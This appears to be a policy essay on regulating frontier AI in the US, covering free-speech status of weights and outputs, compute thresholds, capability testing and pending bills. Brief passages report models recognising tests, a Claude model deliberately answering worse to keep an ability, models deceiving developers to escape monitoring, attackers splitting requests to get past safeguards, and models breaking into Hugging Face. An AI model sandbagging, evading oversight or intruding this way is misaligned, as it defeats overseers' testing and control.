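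Congress put a similar idea into criminal law in 1999. Anyone who teaches people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributes information on how to do so, can go to prison for up to 20 years if they intend it to be used in a violent federal crime, or know that the particular recipient intends this. A chemistry teacher who explains the same reactions to a class without that intent or knowledge commits no crime. In 2020 a US soldier named Jarrett Smith received a 30-month sentence for sharing bomb-making instructions online.

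These laws are hard to apply to a chatbot. A person who taught Smith's teenager, Eric, to make a virus, knowing what he planned, would be breaking the law. A chatbot can't be prosecuted, and its developer probably knows nothing about Eric. A useful rule for AI would have to apply without proof of intent or knowledge, but courts accept the existing laws largely because they require that proof. The lawyer Michel Paradis, who wrote *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), is more optimistic. He thinks the precedents would support a ban on AI systems that generate instructions for murder-for-hire or making illegal drugs.

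### Files for 3D-printed guns

A file that a 3D printer can turn into a gun is harder to classify than a manual. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including one for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give these files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company and a gun-rights group sued.

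In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), accepts that some code is speech but holds that purely functional code is not. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while running code may express nothing. She told judges to consider the code's form and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. She also wrote that free-speech protections do not automatically invalidate laws against distributing destructive computer viruses or ransomware.

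Krause drew on earlier cases about faulty information. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, like compasses, because pilots simply rely on them. But when readers of a mushroom encyclopaedia fell ill after trusting its advice, a court treated the book as pure expression. Both contained practical information that could kill people who followed it, so the boundary between product and expression is not obvious.

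Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its gun files expressed or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add this to its complaint. The ruling did not decide that such files are unprotected. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of protecting their code if judges find it expressive enough. Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case, and the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026).

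### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues there is no general right to distribute model weights. People write source code partly for one another, but weights are billions of numbers that control what a machine does, and even an expert can't understand them by reading them. He allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, though the government could still win. A ban on weights might also interfere with users' right to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code were not speech. He thinks the second exception matters less while most people use models through a company's website.

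Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms. Engineers write these in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them in universities. On this view, if the US adopted a version of China's draft, the licence requirement for weights might well survive, but the one for training methods would restrict speech. Keeping AI research secret, as the government does with nuclear data, would be a prior restraint of the most suspect kind, and Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers could justify it.

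Paradis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He treats algorithms as instructions, which the government has more freedom to regulate. But he considers the weights of a language model "pure speech", because they encode a body of human writing that people chose and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He points out that although people can't read the weights, they can't read the pits on a CD either, and the music on it is still protected. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to any law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models.

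Paradis and Rozenshtein disagree about what makes something speech. Paradis looks at what went into the weights, while Rozenshtein looks at what people use them for. Rozenshtein's approach is closer to Krause's, and the comparison with a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD plays back a recording somebody chose, while a model produces answers its developer has never seen. Weights could still count as speech under Krause's test, which depends on the circumstances. A university group that publishes a small model so that other scientists can study its internal workings has a better claim to be communicating than a company that publishes a large one for customers to run.

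### Whether answers are speech

A model's answers are mostly sentences, so they look much more like speech than its weights do. But Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody with free-speech rights is speaking. The AI has no constitutional rights. Its developer may disagree with a given answer and has usually never thought about its subject. The user asked for something new, and is no more the author of the answer than someone who asks another person a question is the author of the reply. A company's speech rights come from the people in it, so they don't protect the answer if none of those people is speaking.

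*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, starts instead with readers' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that if people have a right to read a foreign government's propaganda, they should also have a right to read a chatbot's answers. He adds that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits, and that the Supreme Court recently confirmed that editorial choices are protected. He fears that officials who could control what chatbots write would use this power to control what they write about politics and history.

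Salib also accepts that readers have rights, so the disagreement is about how strong those rights are. For speech by someone without First Amendment rights, he thinks the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to interfere. That wording comes from a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a Belgian Marxist from the country, although American academics wanted to hear him in person. Barthold leaves the case off his list of precedents because he thinks it helps neither side. Judges defer to the government unusually often in immigration cases like this one, so Salib's test may not extend to a chatbot used at home. When somebody uses a model as a tool for their own speech, for example to edit an article, Salib would apply intermediate scrutiny.

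Mark and Scher take a position between these two. They think a court would probably protect text a person produces with a model, as an amplified form of that person's speech, but would not give the model its own rights.

After a teenager in Florida killed himself following conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, his mother sued the company that runs the service. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), one of the first rulings on whether chatbot output is protected speech, the judge refused, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The ruling let the case go ahead but did not finally decide whether chatbot answers are protected. According to Barthold, who considers the reasoning plainly wrong, the case later settled, so it never produced a final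 answer.

The outcome may also depend on what the output does. An explanation of how attacks on hospitals usually work resembles a book, and many courts would probably protect it. A working attack program resembles a gun file. An agent's commands go straight to a machine, and the court in *Corley* held that although computer code can be protected speech, the government has more room to regulate what the code makes a computer do. The argument that AI only produces information is therefore more useful in court for chatbots than for the agents that worry Smith.

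### A licence to publish weights

Suppose Congress required developers to get a licence before they published the weights of any model that, in official tests, gave substantial help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House has already considered vetting models before release. It also told Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied.

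If Rozenshtein is right, publishing weights is usually not speech, and the government would need only a rational reason for the law. Protecting people from epidemics and cyberattacks would easily qualify.

If weights are speech, the level of scrutiny depends largely on how Congress words the test that triggers the law. A law triggered by a model's ability to break into a test network targets what the model does, much like the DVD law, and would probably face intermediate scrutiny. A law triggered by the model's written answers about viruses looks more like a rule about content. Mark and Scher think courts might apply strict scrutiny to such a law, but that the government could still win. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two organisations the government had listed as terrorist. The government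 did not have to show that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest, but under strict scrutiny the government would also have to show that the law was narrow enough and would work, which would be harder. If Chinese companies had already published comparable weights, a developer could argue that the licence would restrict an American's speech without keeping the ability from anyone. It could also argue that the government should first require screening of every DNA order, since that would restrict no speech. This second argument is fairly strong for biology, where Congress has not yet required universal screening, but weaker for computer attacks, which have no similar chokepoint.

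The scheme would also need fair procedures. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- a right to challenge a refusal in court
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic would be a poor model for such a law, because it arrived by private letter and set no definite criteria for its return. A better law might name the tests and the scores that matter, and grant the licence automatically unless officials went to court within, say, 30 days. That would protect developers from officials who never reply, but it would leave no time for a laboratory trial like the one in 2025. The burden of proof would also matter a great deal, because whoever bears it will often lose when the evidence is uncertain, and Anthropic has found it hard to be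 sure whether its own models have crossed its thresholds.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible even for a government that expects to win in court. The scheme would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech, and in the meantime the protections would make it harder for the government to refuse a company a licence for criticising the President. They would do little about informal requests like the one over Mythos, because a court has nothing to review if the company complies.

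### How far the law favours physical control

Free-speech law gives physical controls a limited advantage. A company that must screen DNA orders can object to the cost, but it would struggle to argue that selling DNA is speech. The same is true of selling chips or centrifuges. Officials who regulate these goods avoid most of the arguments over whether model weights and answers are protected speech. If they restrict weights or answers instead, a court applying strict scrutiny may ask why they did not start with physical controls.

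Guns are an exception. In September 2026 a federal judge in Delaware upheld the state's ban on distributing files for 3D-printed guns, because the challengers had not shown that the code was expressive. In the same ruling she struck down its bans on making untraceable guns and on printing guns at home, according to CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional*. Those controls on physical production failed because the Second Amendment protects guns. It has never protected viruses or the machines that print DNA, so the ruling is little threat to DNA screening.

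Rules that only require developers to disclose information can also raise free-speech problems, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, identify California as an early test of whether a state can require AI companies to disclose facts about their models. A law that made developers report what their models can do, without restricting what they publish, might therefore still be challenged in court.

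## Controlling capabilities: compute thresholds, tests and licences

California's main AI safety law, and a similar one that takes effect in New York in January, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators chose a compute threshold because computation is easy to measure and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, not because anyone thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly that point. A government can instead test each model for the dangerous ability itself. This is a better guide if the test is good, but it takes far more work.

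### Thresholds in current law

President Biden set the first American compute threshold in October 2023. He ordered companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

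| Law | Threshold in operations | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California, but with 72 hours to report an incident |

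The European Union presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", though the developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it used less computation. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it can order them to withdraw a model.

The two state laws rely mostly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Neither state can block a model's release. New York's legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that would have barred releases posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).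 The governor had that part removed. In Utah, a Republican's bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### How a fixed threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is h months, then after t months:

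computation needed = original computation × ½^(t/h)

A level of ability that would have required 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would require far fewer by December 2026.

| Halving time | Halvings in 38 months | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.7 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 4.75 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 7.6 | 5.2 × 10²³ |

On the central estimate, the same ability now takes about one twenty-seventh of the computation, so a model with that ability would fall below the European threshold as well as the American ones. Epoch's data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. But the Chinese model that US government testers judged comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 is direct evidence of the problem, because it took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

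As developers' budgets grow, more models exceed any given compute threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more unremarkable models while missing efficient ones that have the capabilities legislators feared.

Compute thresholds need repeated updating, and the laws differ on who may change them. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, while a California agency can only recommend changes. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing above 10²⁶ operations. Under their bill, the Secretary of Energy could suggest a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress would probably not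 approve a new definition as often as every eight months.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that rules based on technical properties, such as the computation used in training, end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A program that screens job applicants has one purpose, so regulators know which harms to look for. A general model might write children's stories, legal documents or software, and these uses have little in common beyond such technical properties.

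This is a good reason not to ban models above a threshold, but a weaker reason not to use the threshold to decide who must run tests. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to test the resulting model. The more serious gap is in the coverage of small biological design tools. Biden's lower threshold for biological models was meant to cover these, but none of the three current laws has an equivalent.

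### From a threat to a release decision

A test of dangerous capability needs a particular danger in mind. Leading developers have written frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model fails. Anthropic's biological safeguards show the usual sequence:

1. **Threat model.** The company describes who might do what. One of its cases is a person with a basic scientific education who tries to make a known biological weapon.
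2. **Test.** Cheap automated questions come first. If a model does too well on them for the company to dismiss the danger, experts try to get dangerous help from it, or volunteers attempt part of the task with and without it.
3. **Threshold.** The company decides whether the results show significant help, or at least whether it can still rule that out.
4. **Safeguard.** For a model over the threshold, Anthropic adds filters that block dangerous conversations, and stronger security so that nobody can steal the weights and run them without the filters.
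5. **Release decision.** The company releases the model to everyone, releases it with restrictions, or holds it back.

For Claude Opus 4, the extra security included limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need far longer to copy them, and staff would have more time to notice.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions most of the tests and makes the decision. It can also rewrite the framework, so the framework restrains the company only as far as the company wants. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models until it had safeguards to match. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing, perhaps correctly, that stopping alone would do little good if less careful rivals carried on.

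### What the tests miss

A test shows what a model did for one set of testers. The same model might perform much better with better instructions, more computing time or better tools, and determined attackers have longer to try than a company preparing a release. This problem is known as weak elicitation, and it is why AISI treats its cyber test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Models can also recognise tests. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave an earlier Claude model some arithmetic problems, along with a document indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic ability. The model got more answers wrong. It is unclear how often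 this happens in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that hid an ability well would look like a model without it.

Other abilities appear only after release, when users connect a model to new tools, combine it with other models or train it further. Researchers used further training to restore some of the viral knowledge that Evo 2's developers had left out. A developer that hosts its own model can test it again and tighten the filters. Once the weights are public, the government can still test the model for new abilities, but it can't remove them from the copies people already have.

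Tests can also overstate the risk a model poses. In 2025, models scored well on written biology questions but made no clear difference to how novices performed in a laboratory. Wang and colleagues think the link between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks is often weak. A regulator who relied only on written scores might needlessly hold back a useful model.

### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

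Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much of this testing is misdirected. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that whether an output does harm depends on its context, which the model usually has no information about. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into giving away a password. The text may be identical to an ordinary message from a bank or an employer. The link makes the email criminal, and the attacker can add it afterwards. A model that refused to write any email a criminal could use would have to refuse most office work.

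They concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email filters and browsers that block dangerous websites. They still thought tests were useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The spies who used Claude in 2025 illustrate the point about context, since they got past its safeguards by splitting an attack into jobs that looked innocent individually.

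The argument works less well for rare and specific knowledge. Nearly everyone who asks for a polite email has a good reason, but very few people need detailed help making a virus spread more easily, so a developer can refuse nearly all requests for that help while turning away few legitimate users. An agent's ability to break into a hardened network without help is also a property of the model and its tools, even if the person using it owns the network.

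Kapoor, Narayanan and a large group of colleagues also argued in 2024 that researchers should measure the *marginal risk* of publishing a model's weights:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

A chatbot that repeats a passage from a library book adds little risk, however alarming the passage. Anthropic made this kind of argument in June 2026, when it objected that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. A proper estimate of the added risk must also account for existing defences and how easily people could strengthen them.

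The result depends heavily on what counts as "without it". If the comparison is with the last model released, each new one may add very little. Suppose each model makes an attack 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous one did. After ten models, the attack is more than six times as likely to succeed, although no single release looked important. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a person with only the internet.

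### Resilience or non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend their case from single models to policy as a whole. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They compare two ways of preparing for misuse, non-proliferation and resilience. Non-proliferation means restricting who has powerful models, through licences, limits on publishing weights and similar rules. Resilience means making society better able to prevent harm, limit it and recover from it, regardless of who has the models. Their examples of resilience measures include stronger computer security, more research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and better reporting of incidents.

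They have two main objections to non-proliferation. First, it fails unless nearly every capable developer in the world complies, and falling costs keep adding developers. Second, it makes society more fragile by giving a few companies great power and making everybody depend on the same few models, so one flaw can affect everyone at once. Resilience measures can be adopted without predicting which model will be dangerous, and many would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

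Comparable open-weight models follow closed ones within months, which supports their view, since a restriction that lasts a few months cannot be the main defence. Their expectation of gradual change is less well supported. Only eight months after a model first took over AISI's small, weakly defended network, two models defeated AISI's hardest one. Resilience is also slow to build, and some of it depends on legislation that Congress has not passed. It is a poor defence against an engineered epidemic, where recovery might come only after millions of deaths.

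A more practical reply is that a developer can measure how much a model helps and then withhold or restrict it. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and gave it only to selected defenders. The model had found security flaws that people had missed for decades (Mondaq, 2026). The tests measured the model's abilities, and Anthropic then controlled the context by choosing users who would repair the flaws. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that harm depends on context, but it also shows that a rule triggered by a model's abilities can be useful.

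The decision was also entirely Anthropic's, and another company could have sold the same model on the day it finished training. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that Anthropic meant to be responsible, but objects that this leaves the public dependent on the judgement of a few executives.

### The federal review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review of new models. A classified test of a model's ability to attack computers triggers the review, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to anyone else, and work with officials to choose which organisations get it first. That part of the order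 does not authorise compulsory licensing.

In practice the review may be less voluntary than it sounds, because government pressure on other developers gives a company a strong reason to volunteer. According to Mondaq, Anthropic showed the government its new model before release and cooperated on reducing the risks, but the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it ten days after Trump signed the order. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of approved organisations.

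Officials completed the framework for the review by the start of August and have kept it confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model.

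De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks a review before release is reasonable in principle, but wants the government to publish what triggers it. Export rules have long had public triggers. Companies knew what encryption key length required a licence, and they know the performance score for chips, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the government might publish a list of the kinds of attack a model must be able to carry out before the review applies. Officials would have to write the list carefully, since a developer could train a model to fall just short of a published test. That seems a smaller problem than a secret standard that officials could apply differently to a company they dislike.

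Outside audits are the next step. In September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provided for internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House task force has now given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

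### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It uses the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger companies. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The largest developers would also need assessments by government-licensed private organisations. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk",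 as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complained that this version let developers decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would let states keep stronger laws and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. It still contains no binding federal safety standards.

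Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a true licensing system, in which developers of advanced models would need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others.

| | What triggers it | Who tests | What the government may then do |
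|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review (June 2026) | A classified test of cyber ability, if the developer takes part | Government | Use the model for up to 30 days and help choose its first users |
| FRONTIER | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Licensed private organisations | Fine the developer, or suspend its work if catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR | Plans to release an advanced model | Independent organisations | Refuse approval |
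| SAFE AI | Plans to use a frontier model, inside the company or outside | Government evaluators | Block the model, order an emergency halt, or limit how fast abilities grow |

SAFE AI covers internal use, which matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so a licence required only for release would not have applied to them. FRONTIER partly addresses this by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

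Who does the testing matters nearly as much as what triggers it. Private assessors depend on developers for business unless the law prevents it, and few of them exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a commentary on one plan for testing before release, suggests that the government might test models faster and more independently, since only about five companies build the leading ones. But it warns that any such requirement would be only as strong as the agency behind it, so CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would need the staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

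A licensing office could also be too slow. Mark and Scher compare AI licensing with the approval of aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear reactors. They like the comparison with drugs because regulators follow a medicine from its first trials and are less likely to be surprised at the end. But they warn that normal federal rulemaking may not keep pace with AI. Under the SAFE AI draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's other measures would start only after 18 months. At Epoch's central rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall almost fivefold in that time.

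Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have more reason than the current majority to pass something like these bills, but Trump could veto them. None of the three bills could take back an open-weight model that a Chinese company has already published, so they would mostly govern what American companies do first.

### Rules for the company instead of the model

Some proposals would regulate the developers likely to build dangerous models, which avoids having to define a dangerous model. In 2025 Dean Ball, who had earlier argued for controls on DNA, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year. A regulator would examine each company's security, internal use of AI and general conduct. A large developer could not avoid the rules by training a smaller model, and a university with one unusually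 big model would not be covered.

Anthropic has drafted a similar bill. The framework behind it would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials much better than Anthropic was protected in June. However, the framework would also override some state laws. The government may also find it hard to prove such a risk before anybody has been hurt.

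The framework Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October would go much further. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. All of them would have to renew their charters every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company".

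Company rules suit dangers that only a large organisation can create, such as those from a huge training run or from thousands of AI agents doing research. They are less useful against a small firm with a specialised biology model, or a person who removes the safeguards from another developer's model. Financial thresholds also become outdated, as compute thresholds do. If training keeps getting cheaper, a company that spends well under $1 billion a year will be able to build what only the largest developers can build now.
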